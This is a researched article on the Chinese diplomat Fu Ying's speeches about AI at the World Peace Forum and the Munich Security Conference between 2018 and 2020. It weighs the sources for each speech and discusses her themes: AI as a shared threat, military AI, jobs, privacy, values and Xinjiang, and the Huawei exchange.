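# Fu Ying's speeches on AI at the Munich Security Conference and the World Peace Forum

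## Who Fu Ying is and where she spoke about AI

Fu Ying is a Chinese diplomat and foreign-policy scholar who spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) between 2018 and 2020 at two international security conferences, the World Peace Forum in Beijing and the Munich Security Conference (MSC) in Germany. In her remarks on technology, she repeatedly argued that AI threatens all countries alike, that technology is a tool that need not divide political systems, and that China and the United States should cooperate on AI despite their rivalry. Few full transcripts are available, so most of what the public can read about her remarks comes from organisers, participants and the press.

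### Career

Fu joined China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 1978 and worked for many years on Asia, according to *FU Ying*, the official biography from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She was the founding chair of CISS. In 1992 she joined the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Cambodia, and in 1997 she went to the Chinese embassy in Indonesia as minister counsellor. She was later ambassador to Australia from 2004 to 2007 and to the United Kingdom from 2007 to 2009, then vice foreign minister until 2013, first for Europe and afterwards for Asia. The Hertie School, a public-policy university in Berlin, and the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on global governance, both publish these dates. Their biographies are almost identical in wording, so they probably draw on the same CV and count as one source.

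In 2013 Fu moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She chaired its Foreign Affairs Committee and was the congress's spokesperson until 2018, then served as the committee's vice-chair until 2023. All her known appearances to discuss AI at the two conferences were during her years as vice-chair.

Reports from the time often misstated her position. In July 2018 the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* still called her the committee's chairperson. A press report on the news aggregator LINE Today made the same mistake in February 2020. That month McNeice (2020) called her a senior Chinese diplomat in *Chinese diplomat dismisses US Huawei claims made at Munich Security Conference*, a report for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, although she had left the ministry seven years earlier. These small errors all make her post sound closer to the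 conduct of Chinese foreign policy than it was.

She also held positions at research bodies with ties to the state. In March 2019, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *Fu Ying*, she chaired the academic committee of the National Institute for Global Strategy, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

### The two conferences

The MSC began in 1963 as a private initiative of the German publisher Ewald von Kleist, who wanted German lawmakers to understand American security policy better. A foundation has owned it since 2018. The German federal government, the state of Bavaria, the Robert Bosch Stiftung and the energy company EnBW have contributed money to the foundation, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Annual Report 2019* (2020). More than 500 politicians, officials, executives, journalists and scholars come to Munich each February. In 2019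 they included over 30 heads of state and government and almost 100 ministers.

The conference broadcasts most of its debates. It also includes about 130 side events, many with outside hosts, and a number of confidential roundtables. Speaking at Munich can therefore mean giving a speech to ministers, joining an off-the-record breakfast discussion, or asking a question from the floor. Fu's one well-documented AI appearance there was at a town hall hosted by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

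Fu had ties to the Munich Security Conference. The annual report names her in a joint list of members of the foundation's Advisory Council and Board of Trustees, alongside John Kerry, Carl Bildt and Javier Solana. The list does not show which body she sat on.

Tsinghua University runs the World Peace Forum with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a body for unofficial diplomacy. The audience is smaller and more academic than Munich's. About 400 strategists, think-tank heads, foreign envoys and scholars attended the opening in July 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *14th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua*, and the programme had four plenary sessions and 21 panels. Li Luming, the university's president, described it there as China's first high-level non-governmental forum on international security. The "non-governmental" label is questionable, because China's vice president,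 Han Zheng, gave the opening address in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 he used it to promote the government's proposal for AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that steer how AI is built and used.

Fu apparently had no part in running the forum beyond individual sessions. Li Luming is its chairman and Yang Bin, another senior Tsinghua figure, is its secretary-general. Tsinghua University's *13th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua* (2025) already lists both men in those posts. Neither it nor the later account of the forum's leadership mentions Fu. Both accounts are too late to show who held office in 2018 and 2019, but no source from those years lists her in a post either. In 2018 she chaired a discussion of AI, and in 2019 her centre organised the forum's sub-forum on AI, which she moderated. These roles gave her influence over who spoke about AI and under what heading,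 but not over the forum as a whole.

### Her appearances on AI, 2018 to 2026

- 15 July 2018, Beijing, World Peace Forum: keynote speech on AI as a shared threat. A participant's report survives, with short quotations.
- July 2018, Beijing, same gathering: chair in a series of panels on AI. A notice from another participant's institute survives.
- 9 July 2019, Beijing, World Peace Forum: moderator of the sub-forum "Artificial Intelligence: Technology and Governance". The organiser, CISS, published a summary with quotations.
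- 14 February 2020, Munich, alongside the MSC: leader of the Chinese team in an AI dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The record is an organiser's summary, CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020).
- 15 February 2020, Munich, MSC: speaker with Schmidt at the NSCAI's town hall on AI. The conference filmed it, and CISS published a summary.

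The venue in the first entry is uncertain. The participant who described the speech was Gregory Allen, an American analyst, in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Allen placed the keynote at "China's largest international relations conference" and did not name the forum in that sentence. He did attend the World Peace Forum, which he dated to 13–15 July, so the usual view that Fu gave the keynote there is reasonable. But Tsinghua held a second meeting that month, an annual conference for scholars of politics and international relations, and the EastWest Institute said that its expert Lora Saalman spoke at the two meetings on 15–17 July. The keynote was on 15 July, the only day in both date ranges, so it may have been part of the scholars' conference, as may the panels that Fu chaired.

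No source found so far places Fu in an AI session at the Munich Security Conference (MSC) in February 2019, though she may have spoken in one. The only Chinese name among the selected speakers in the MSC's annual report is Yang Jiechi, then a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau, and none of the side events it highlights is about AI. But the weekend had about 130 side events, and a closed session would leave little record. The MSC's background report for the 2019 conference did cover AI. If an account of Fu speaking there exists, her own essays and books are a likely place to find it.

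Two later occasions are easy to mistake for the missing one. In November 2019 Fu discussed AI with Schmidt and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger at the New Economy Forum, a business conference in Beijing. *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (Fu, 2020) presents those remarks from her own notes. Three months after the forum, she spoke with Schmidt again in Munich. Because Schmidt took part in both, someone working from memory could easily combine the year of the first with the location of the second.

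The available sources record no AI appearances by Fu at either venue after February 2020, although she kept going to Munich. Her 2024 panel there dealt with security in the Indo-Pacific (Asia News Network, *Asian regional cooperation highlighted at security meeting*, 2024), and her 2025 panel with maritime tensions in the same region (CISS, *Making Waves*, 2025). She attended again in 2026 and afterwards published her impressions, including her interpretation of the US secretary of state's speech to the Europeans (summarised in China Policy, *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*). She made her best-known recent remarks on AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three days before that year's Munich conference opened (CISS, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*).

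Fu does not seem to have spoken about AI at Munich any earlier, either. CGTN's *China reiterates non-first-use principle of nuclear weapons* reported that she spoke there about nuclear weapons while she still chaired the parliamentary committee. In February 2018 the MSC held a public event about AI and modern conflict, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described a panel without Fu, made up of a president, a general, a former NATO head and a campaigner.

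### How far to trust the record

Of Fu Ying's appearances, the 2020 town hall is the one readers are most likely to be able to check. The Munich Security Conference's media library lists *Townhall on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and ATN's *Live from Munich Security Conference a Town Hall on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced a live stream. A recording shows what she said and in what tone, while every other account reflects someone's choice of what to include.

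Most summaries of Fu's remarks were written by someone at her own centre, CISS. Its *China And US Should Join Hands In AI Governance* (2020), which summarizes the town hall, is reliable on basic facts but less so on emphasis. The host, main speakers and moderator, Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, all match the conference's entry. The headline attaches Fu's name to a call for the two countries to join hands, but in the text the only remark about the promise of cooperation between China and the United States comes from Schmidt. Fu talks about jobs, privacy, lawmaking and values. She may well have made the same appeal in the room, as she did elsewhere, but the summary is not evidence that she did. It also paraphrases nearly everything, so its sentences should not be quoted as her words.

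Allen's account of the 2018 keynote has the advantage that he worked for neither Fu nor the organisers, although he came to Beijing at their invitation. He quoted her directly but did not mention which language she used. Saalman's panels that week were in Chinese, so Allen's English quotations may be translations. He was writing to show American policymakers that Chinese officials had begun to worry about an AI arms race, and he chose quotations relevant to that. The rest of the speech's content is unknown.

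Journalists covering Fu at Munich in 2020 focused mostly on her challenge from the audience to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, over American warnings about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. McNeice reported that Fu said "Technology is a tool" during that exchange, which took place the day before the AI town hall. She was defending Huawei, so applying the remark to AI extends it beyond its original context.

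Fu held a post in a state body in 2018, 2019 and 2020, so she was not a former official free to say what she liked. In their accounts of the town hall, the Munich Security Conference introduced her as deputy chairwoman of the parliamentary committee, while CISS introduced her as its own chair. Neither post gave her authority to commit China to anything. That weekend she also led the Chinese side in a Track II dialogue, an unofficial format in which scholars and former officials talk without negotiating for their governments. CISS's *Fu Ying attends Msc dinner discussion* (2020) describes a dinner that same weekend on whether a US–China cold war was under way, where she gave a keynote beside Kerry.

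Fu Ying is best read as something between an envoy and a private scholar. Someone with her posts was unlikely to contradict Chinese policy in front of foreign ministers, so her speeches are decent evidence of what the Chinese government was content for foreigners to hear. They are much weaker evidence of what it had decided, and no available source shows that anyone instructed her or approved a text. Where she described a Chinese position, it is safer to look for it in a government document as well.

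Allen put the point more sharply in a footnote to his 2019 report, writing that Fu "plays an important role in advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences". He cited page 64 of *Chinese Influence & American Interests*, a 2018 study from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, under the names of Larry Diamond and Orville Schell. The footnote gives no example of its own, and it concerns American think tanks, which made up only part of the audience in Munich or Beijing. The description is hardly surprising for a career diplomat, and it could be true even if she believed every word she said about AI. In the passage that the footnote accompanies, Allen still used her keynote as his first piece of evidence for what Chinese officials were thinking, and added that diplomats and military scholars had told him much the same in private.

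## AI as a threat shared by all countries

Fu Ying's case for treating AI as a common threat has four steps: AI endangers mankind, its risks cross borders, no country can contain them alone, and states should therefore cooperate and agree on norms before harm occurs. No single speech on record contains all four. The danger to mankind and the call for early cooperation come from her keynote of 15 July 2018, and the point about borders comes from the sub-forum she moderated on 9 July 2019. She does not say outright in either record that no country can contain the risks alone, but the argument depends on that premise.

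### The keynote of July 2018

Two short quotations from the speech survive, both in Allen's CNAS report. Fu said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the "threat of the new [AI] technology to mankind" (Allen's brackets). She added, "We believe that we should cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI." Allen also reported, without quoting her, that China was interested in a leading role in creating norms to reduce the risks.

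She most likely gave the speech at the World Peace Forum, the only July event among the conferences Allen listed in his acknowledgements. The forum met on 14 and 15 July, according to Tsinghua University's *International security*, and its programme included a panel on "Artificial Intelligence and Security" and a roundtable on AI. But no keynote by Fu appears in the university's account, so she may instead have spoken at the scholars' conference Tsinghua held the same week.

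No Chinese text of the keynote appears to be public. The closest text is an essay on how AI affects international relations, which Fu published in Chinese in 2019. *Syllabus* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) lists it with an informal English translation. It is also unclear whether she or Tsinghua put forward any AI principles that week. Saalman, who spoke on the panels, said that China's development of "Artificial Intelligence Principles" showed its wish to shape norms abroad as well as at home. But the EastWest Institute did not list these principles or name their author.

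The evidence only partly supports Fu's claim that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed. There is decent support on the policy side. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, published a white paper in September 2018 urging the government to avoid AI arms races. Jack Ma, the chairman of the internet company Alibaba, said at Davos in January 2019 that competition over AI could lead to war. There is less evidence that researchers agreed. Allen cited the China analyst Jeffrey Ding's count of AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Of 3,462 signatories, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. People may have many reasons for not signing a foreign letter, and Allen called the evidence limited.

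### What "threat" means

In 2018, discussion of the threat was mostly about war. Allen understood Fu to be describing a danger to international security, and the Chinese officials he met gave him examples. One feared that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a state that sends machines risks fewer of its own people. Others expected more misperception and accidental escalation, since armed forces had no settled norms for using such systems. Both sides share the threat of such accidents because both would lose in a war that neither wanted.

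Misuse of AI is less clearly a shared threat. Rand Waltzman of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told the 2019 sub-forum that stopping hackers was the biggest problem he had met in three decades of work on AI. Every country faces hackers, but some governments also employ them, and a government that gains from an attack does not share the threat with its victim. Surveillance is even harder to describe as a shared threat. Allen quoted Wang Ning, a general in China's People's Armed Police, who boasted in October 2018 of using big data and face recognition against "terrorists" in Xinjiang, home to the persecuted Uighur minority. Describing AI as a threat facing all countries can easily leave out how governments use it against their own people.

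The phrase "threat to mankind" also suggests machines that escape human control, but nothing that survives from the keynote shows that Fu meant this. Sixteen months later, Fu (2019), in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, described superintelligent AI as still far off, while noting that fear was growing along with expectations. She discussed the subject at greater length in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, a later essay on *The Age of AI*, a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Much of the essay reports other people's fears, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI may eventually be able to influence or even control people. Fu's own stated worry was narrower. She argued that AI can follow rules and optimise outcomes but cannot reject war after seeing suffering, as people can, so it is dangerous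 to entrust it with such decisions. In Paris in 2025 she also spoke of more ordinary risks from using AI in fields such as finance and medicine, according to CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025).

These threats need different remedies. Two armies that fear an accidental war need ways to talk in a crisis and some agreement on what their machines may do. Stopping hacking requires better defences and police cooperation across borders. To prevent loss of control, the developers of the most advanced systems, most of whom work for companies, have to change their behaviour. A government could sincerely support cooperation on one of these threats and have no interest in the others.

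### From shared risk to common rules

At the 2019 sub-forum, Fu said that AI's risks "can cross the borders and become a worldwide problem". She said the international community should therefore look for a form of international governance "through dialogue and joint efforts", as the CISS summary words it in English.

A risk that crosses borders does not always require a joint response. Each country can handle the risks of imported food at home, for example. AI is different, according to the account Fu later took from Kissinger and his co-authors, because people can develop and run a program wherever there is a computer with a network connection. Software, unlike factories and missile sites, mostly leaves no traces. A country with strict rules for its own laboratories would therefore remain exposed to what others build.

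Gregory Allen, who also spoke at the sub-forum, compared AI to electricity. He said electricity caused many accidents and fires when it was new, and became safe because people put great effort into using it safely. A country can do much of that kind of work on its own, so the comparison suggests that AI is less of a shared threat. But it fits faulty products better than weapons, because the danger from weapons lies in what someone else has built and intends to do with it.

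Fu also wanted states to act quickly, or "preemptively". She explained why most clearly in the notes for her remarks to the New Economy Forum in November 2019. She recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union went through many crises, some of which threatened to destroy humanity, before they accepted limits on themselves. She asked whether today's world needed an even bigger crisis to find the right path. The Cold War example also supports a gloomier reading, in which rivals accept limits only after they have frightened each other.

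### The sub-forum of July 2019

Fu told the sub-forum that China "has been leading the world in this field", by which she seems to have meant drafting norms for AI. As evidence she cited two recent documents. The first was the Beijing AI Principles, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Ding and colleagues considered arguably China's most significant document on AI ethics up to then. The second was a set of eight governance principles from a committee that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up in February 2019. They cover harmony, fairness, inclusiveness, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, openness, and "agile governance". Their stated aims, in the English text from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), include making AI safe, reliable and controllable and building "a human community with a shared future", a phrase Chinese diplomats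 often use.

Fu's claim about who came first does not hold up, because China was joining many others that already had AI principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a survey from December 2018, had collected 27 sets of principles on the general governance of AI, including texts from Japan's communications ministry, the British House of Lords, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Fu was more modest about international order at the same forum. *World Peace Forum calls for joint effort to common benefits* (Guan and Sun, 2019) quotes her as calling China a "late-comer" that should form its own view of multilateralism "out of its interests, needs, and values".

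Sixteen experts took part in two rounds of discussion and disagreed about how urgently AI needed rules. Sun Maosong, the executive deputy director of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought it was too early to write them. He said that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, could win only at a single task within fixed limits, and that tourists might use machine translation but diplomats rarely did. General-purpose language models have since made both examples outdated. His practical worry about writing rules too early has held up better, because rules written for one kind of AI may fit the next one badly. Zhang Bo, the institute's director, was more willing to regulate and wanted a mix of self-discipline, rules and security technology.

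Paul Scharre, from the Washington think tank that published Allen's report, said that people, not machines, should keep control of military decisions. This norm has an advantage over most others because states can adopt it without agreeing on what AI will be able to do in ten years. But Scharre based it on the claim that the human brain is the most advanced cognitive system there is, an argument that weakens as machines improve. Responsibility is a firmer basis because a commander, unlike a computer, can be held responsible for a death.

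Saalman, by then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described military AI as a double-edged sword. It could make countries more secure by improving early warning, defence and reconnaissance, but it could also improve missiles and non-strategic nuclear weapons, feed arms races and widen the gap between strong and weak countries. Her last point complicates Fu's, because if AI widens that gap, all countries may face the threat, but the weaker ones face much more of it and the stronger ones have less reason to make concessions. Tom Stefanick of Brookings doubted that AI would change most military systems in the foreseeable future, and he expected no great gap in military strength as long as countries continued to work together on basic research.

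The CISS summary lists these positions one after another, so it is hard to tell whether the speakers were responding to each other. It includes no reply from Fu to Sun, whose warning about premature rules went directly against her call for norms.

### China's own military AI

Allen compared the keynote with what China was doing and the two were hard to reconcile. In October 2018 Major General Ding Xiangrong, a senior official at the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, told a conference that China meant to use "intelligent technology" to narrow the gap with the most advanced militaries. The next day Zeng Yi, an executive at a Chinese arms company (not the AI scholar of the same name who spoke at the 2019 sub-forum), told the same conference, "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." He predicted that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and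 attack targets without a human decision on each attack, would be common by 2025. The Chinese manufacturer Ziyan had already sold the United Arab Emirates a small drone that, according to the company's website, could carry out precision strikes autonomously.

China's diplomacy on these weapons troubled Allen more. In a position paper for UN talks in April 2018, the Chinese government supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that Allen thought a ban would be "unnecessary and useless". One feature the paper listed was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would affect almost nothing that China and others were building. Allen called the paper the strongest sign in China's behaviour that it might be insincere, and thought it had brought China good press without China having to give anything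 up.

Even so, he did not conclude that Chinese officials were lying about their fears. He wrote that states have often deplored an arms race while taking part in it. He was right, because a government that fears an arms race and does not trust its rivals has good reason to arm. The drones and the generals' speeches are therefore compatible with real worry. The UN paper is more damaging, because no rival forced China to choose that definition. But it counts against the Chinese government more than against Fu, as there is no sign that she helped write it.

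At the forum's private roundtable on AI in 2018, a senior scholar from a Chinese military think tank told Allen that he favoured "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He said they would be unusually hard to build because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor. These properties also make it hard for any country to contain the risks alone, so they strengthen Fu's case for cooperation while making it harder to check whether the other side is keeping its promises. Rules about conduct may avoid part of this problem, since an attack on a dam is easier to see than a line of code.

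In *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhu, Feng and other scholars at Fu's centre described competing proposals to borrow from arms control, to ban lethal autonomous weapons completely, and to steer how the technology develops. They concluded that none could prevail in the short term.

### From prevention to management

By December 2020 Fu's language had changed. "Experts think that since the weaponisation of artificial intelligence is inevitable," she told another forum at Tsinghua, "we need to find an appropriate governance path." Zheng's *China-US relations*, a report for the South China Morning Post, quoted her from a transcript. Fu attributed this judgement to experts but based her own proposal on it. She proposed an inclusive international committee that would draw up norms through joint discussion and research. That month she also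 published an article with John Allen, a retired American general who was president of Brookings and led an unofficial dialogue on military AI with her. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) called for both countries to develop common norms despite their worsening relations.

In 2018 Fu Ying wanted to prevent the threat, but she later took AI weapons as given and asked how states should manage them. The later position is easier for a military power to accept because it doesn't require anyone to stop building them. But once governments treat weaponisation as inevitable, each can use that to justify its own programme, and the remaining questions are which targets to spare and how much human control to keep.

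### The theme at later forums

The World Peace Forum continued to discuss AI as a common danger, mostly without Fu. At its video conference in June 2020, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for a ban on machines that decide to kill people and urged countries to avoid an AI arms race. The physicist Max Tegmark said that global problems need global cooperation. CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020) does not list Fu among the speakers.

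In July 2025 the forum held two panels on AI, one on its risks and regulation and the other on armed conflict, according to Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency. At the second, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, warned that AI leaves people less time to react and so raises the risk of misjudgement and unintended escalation, much as Chinese officials had told Allen seven years earlier. The AI scholar Zeng Yi worried that people could lose control of AI, either because swarms of drones overwhelm their human operators or because language models evolve beyond the limits set for them (CISS, 2025). Bruno Angelet, Belgium's ambassador to China, said that a person must always be accountable for battlefield decisions. Xiao said that even the smallest consensus was extremely hard to reach amid geopolitical tension, and that scientists' warnings about military AI had received little attention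 from governments. None of the three published accounts, from Xinhua, CISS and the Red Cross, mentions Fu.

At the UN, states adopted guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019. The Secretary-General cited them in the Security Council in July 2023, when he backed a ban on such weapons that operate without human control. In July 2025 Angelet and the law professor Gregory Gordon were still calling for a binding agreement, while the General Assembly had begun to collect views on military AI more broadly under resolution 79/239, and the Red Cross responded, according to ICRC's *China* (2025).

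In his address to the 2026 forum, Vice President Han Zheng promised to work towards a global system of AI governance "based on broad consensus" and called for a people-centred approach. Tsinghua University listed the themes of the four plenary sessions as the Middle East, relations between major powers, the Global South and regional conflicts. Its report does not mention an AI panel or Fu. In September 2026 Xiao Qian, from Fu's centre, still cited the cross-border risks of the most advanced AI models as a reason for China and the United States to keep talking.

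## Technology, values and the pace of law

At the NSCAI's town hall in Munich on 15 February 2020, Fu Ying spoke more about how AI would affect jobs, privacy, lawmaking and values than about war. She spoke with Eric Schmidt in a dialogue moderated by Kersti Kaljulaid, and John Allen of Brookings commented on the discussion.

The only detailed account found so far is Zhu Rongsheng's CISS summary. Neither the Munich Security Conference's entry, which leaves out John Allen, nor ATN's notice of the live stream reports anything the speakers said, so this section relies on Zhu's paraphrase of the discussion.

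In his opening remarks, Schmidt said that developers meant AI to help people such as doctors, not to replace them. He thought machines that enslave humans were too far off to worry about, and was more concerned about the harm AI's errors could do now. At Munich two years earlier, he had said the "movie-inspired death scenarios" were "one to two decades away" (Defense News, 2018).

### Jobs

Fu began by saying China was fortunate that long economic growth and a solid base in science and manufacturing had prepared it to use AI just as the technology became useful. But she said AI would also do harm, for example to employment. In a CISS survey, more than half of young people worried about losing out on work and being unable to use what they had learned. She expected AI to replace most formulaic jobs and create new ones, as earlier technological revolutions had done, and said governments needed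 a system to help people adapt.

The survey is weak evidence of how young Chinese people felt. CISS published it five days after the town hall as a "pre-research report" called *Risks and Governance of AI from the Perspective of Chinese Youth* (2020). It used two questionnaires, one of which had an extra question asking for a one-sentence comment on the future of AI. CISS's page on the survey does not give the sample size or explain how the centre found its respondents. By contrast, when CISS polled Chinese adults on international security in 2024, it reported setting quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence, and keeping 2,662 responses from 5,646 participants.

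Later polls suggest the worry was real. In April 2025 People's Tribune (2025), a magazine run by the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, asked young people to pick their ten biggest concerns from a list of 20. Of 4,273 respondents, 71.59% chose an option that combined good jobs with the impact of AI. Only housing and the cost of city life ranked higher. Some who chose the combined option may have been thinking about jobs and hardly at all about AI.

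Young Chinese people who worry about work are not necessarily hostile to AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University about AI, and 80% expected it to do more good than harm. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports 2025 data in which 40% of Generation Z respondents in the United States called the dangers of AI "very serious". The Chinese figure was about 13%, according to Trellis' *Global AI sentiment gap emerges between Gen Z in U.S. and China*.

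Fu's comparison with earlier revolutions is more doubtful. New work did appear after those revolutions, but often decades later and for people other than those who had lost their jobs. The Chinese economist Cai Fang argues that AI's effect on jobs differs from earlier technological unemployment. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai calls for changes to social welfare and to household registration, which ties many public services to a person's registered home. Other Chinese researchers consider a severe shock inevitable and want the government to step in early, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

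Schmidt's remedy was more spending on education and training. He added that automation could help China in particular, since its population is ageing and machines could do manual work as the number of young people falls. But automation would do little for graduates who cannot find suitable jobs, and youth unemployment in China is close to 17%, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*.

### Privacy and the timing of law

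Both speakers thought people could have new technology and keep their privacy. Fu cited her visits to companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, where some healthcare firms had promised to protect their clients through "data masking", which hides the details that identify a person. She said most companies wanted as much data as possible to train their algorithms and were not seeking private information for its own sake.

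Schmidt said developers did not need everyone's data because they could build a model from a limited amount and then apply it widely. He thought protecting users would take more international cooperation, and that China and the United States had great promise as partners in this. The explicit call for cooperation in Zhu's text comes from Schmidt rather than Fu.

Masking only partly protects people. Someone who knows a patient's birth date and the days of a few hospital visits can often pick out the right record without a name. Fu's argument also applies only to companies that train models. A firm building a diagnostic tool has no use for a patient's identity, but a police force uses face recognition to identify people.

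Fu said AI changes so quickly that lawmakers have to work faster than they are used to, but rules that come too early can hold the technology back. By the time society agrees on what to do about a problem, it may be entrenched and may have changed again. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it will do, changing it is much harder.

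Fu noted that governments and companies everywhere were looking for a solution, but she did not propose one. Her warning about early rules is in tension with her 2018 keynote, in which she wanted countries to act "preemptively", and is closer to what Sun Maosong told her sub-forum in 2019. The two positions are compatible if the right moment for a rule depends on the harm. Lawmakers can wait to see how a shopping app treats its customers, because they can correct most mistakes later, but they cannot wait in the same way with a weapon that might start a war. Fu did not make this distinction in Munich, at least in Zhu's account.

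Schmidt was unlikely to press Fu for stricter law. Four months earlier he had spoken at Stanford against regulating AI too heavily, according to VentureBeat's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns against overregulation of AI* (2019). He later favoured firmer limits, at least for the most dangerous uses. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said countries had to settle whether AI may control weapons or replicate itself, according to Yicai Global's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025). Fu's position changed less, and in Paris in February 2025 she still presented China's approach as balancing innovation with the regulation of risk.

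### Shared values and Xinjiang

An audience member asked whether differences between Chinese and Western values would affect how people use AI. Fu answered that ordinary Chinese people largely shared Westerners' underlying principles, including peace, prosperity, human rights and privacy, though the two sides might interpret and describe them differently. Her example was a 2019 Chinese regulation that protects children's personal information online. The regulation is a fair example of Chinese officials defending privacy against companies, but it has no bearing on privacy from the state.

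Schmidt answered the same question by saying that biased data could lead AI to violate basic values, so people had to stay in charge and engineers needed better training in ethics. John Allen, who spoke about war, also wanted people to keep control. He thought military AI could speed up decisions and reduce casualties, but he wanted ethical supervision of both its design and its use. Zhu paraphrases him as saying the purpose was to safeguard "the US values". If that is close to what he said, he was defending American values on a panel where Fu had just described common ones. Schmidt made a similar distinction six months later, when he warned that Chinese leadership in AI could lead to "high-tech authoritarianism" around the world (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's “high-tech authoritarianism”*, Fortune).

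Xinjiang is the hardest case for Fu's claim. In his report for CNAS, Gregory Allen called the persecution of the Uighurs there "extraordinary" and said that AI surveillance had aided it. SenseTime, one of China's leading AI companies, supplied surveillance technology for the region and often sold such products under the label "smart city". A scholar at a Chinese think tank told Allen that he looked forward to a world in which AI made it impossible to commit a crime and escape.

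Chinese officials defend the surveillance as counter-terrorism. When General Wang Ning boasted about Xinjiang, he claimed that the police had intercepted 1,200 terror organisations while they were still planning attacks. Wang appealed to safety, which nearly everyone values, so his defence fits Fu's formula of common values that people interpret differently. But that formula could excuse almost any practice. A better test of whether a government shares a value is what people can do when officials violate it. Wang did not say whether a Uighur whom the system has wrongly marked as a terrorist could find out why, challenge the decision before an independent judge or complain in public without fear.

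Fu also spoke of "ordinary Chinese", who do not decide how the police use AI. She may well have been right about them. The students in the 2024 survey worried more about AI-powered surveillance than about AI's other risks, according to an account of the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. But if many Chinese people dislike surveillance as Westerners do, that counts against the government's practice. The practice has since spread to newer technology. In *The party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, found that the Communist Party was using large language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it starts. ASPI drew on tests of the models, procurement documents and job advertisements.

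No public reply from Fu about AI in Xinjiang has turned up. She had an occasion to give one the day before the town hall, when Nancy Pelosi, answering her, raised the arrest of "millions of Uighurs". The transcript from Pelosi's office, *Speaker Pelosi Remarks at Munich Security Conference* (2020), shows that Fu did not speak again in that session. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said at the conference that American accusations in general were lies, according to the overseas Chinese website Wenxuecity (2020).

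### The Huawei question

Pelosi was speaking on a panel about democracy in the West with Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the German parliament. She said that the Chinese army had created Huawei and that China was using the company to export its "digital autocracy". She also said that China was threatening economic retaliation against countries that refused its technology. She argued that to let Huawei dominate 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, would be to "choose autocracy over democracy". She compared the network to the Roman roads that had allowed the apostles to travel and spread Christianity, and said that democracies had to make sure the new information highway was democratic.

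Fu asked her question from the floor, after a friendly word about Pelosi's earlier visit to China. She said that technology is a tool. She argued that since its reforms began forty years earlier, China had let in Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, and every generation of mobile technology from 1G to 4G had come from the West, yet the Communist Party's system had survived and succeeded. She asked why Huawei's 5G would then threaten Western political systems. "Do you really think the democratic system is so fragile," she asked, that a single company could threaten it?

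Fu's question is a good objection to Pelosi's broadest claim. A German phone network with Chinese equipment still operates under German law, and buying the equipment does not introduce censorship. Pelosi did not explain how the equipment would make a country less democratic. She replied that Huawei had got started by reverse-engineering American technology, condemned China's conduct in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, and told anyone who wanted a free flow of information not to "go near Huawei".

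But Fu left out that China tightly controlled what people could read and say with the equipment it imported during those forty years. Peter Limbourg, the head of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, told her from the floor that her argument would be more credible if China allowed in his programmes, the BBC, Twitter and Facebook. China's experience therefore suggests that a government can safely import foreign technology if it closely supervises its use, which does not reassure countries that do not want such supervision. China's leaders also saw dependence on foreign suppliers as a risk. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must reduce its dependence on other countries for key technologies, as CNAS reported.

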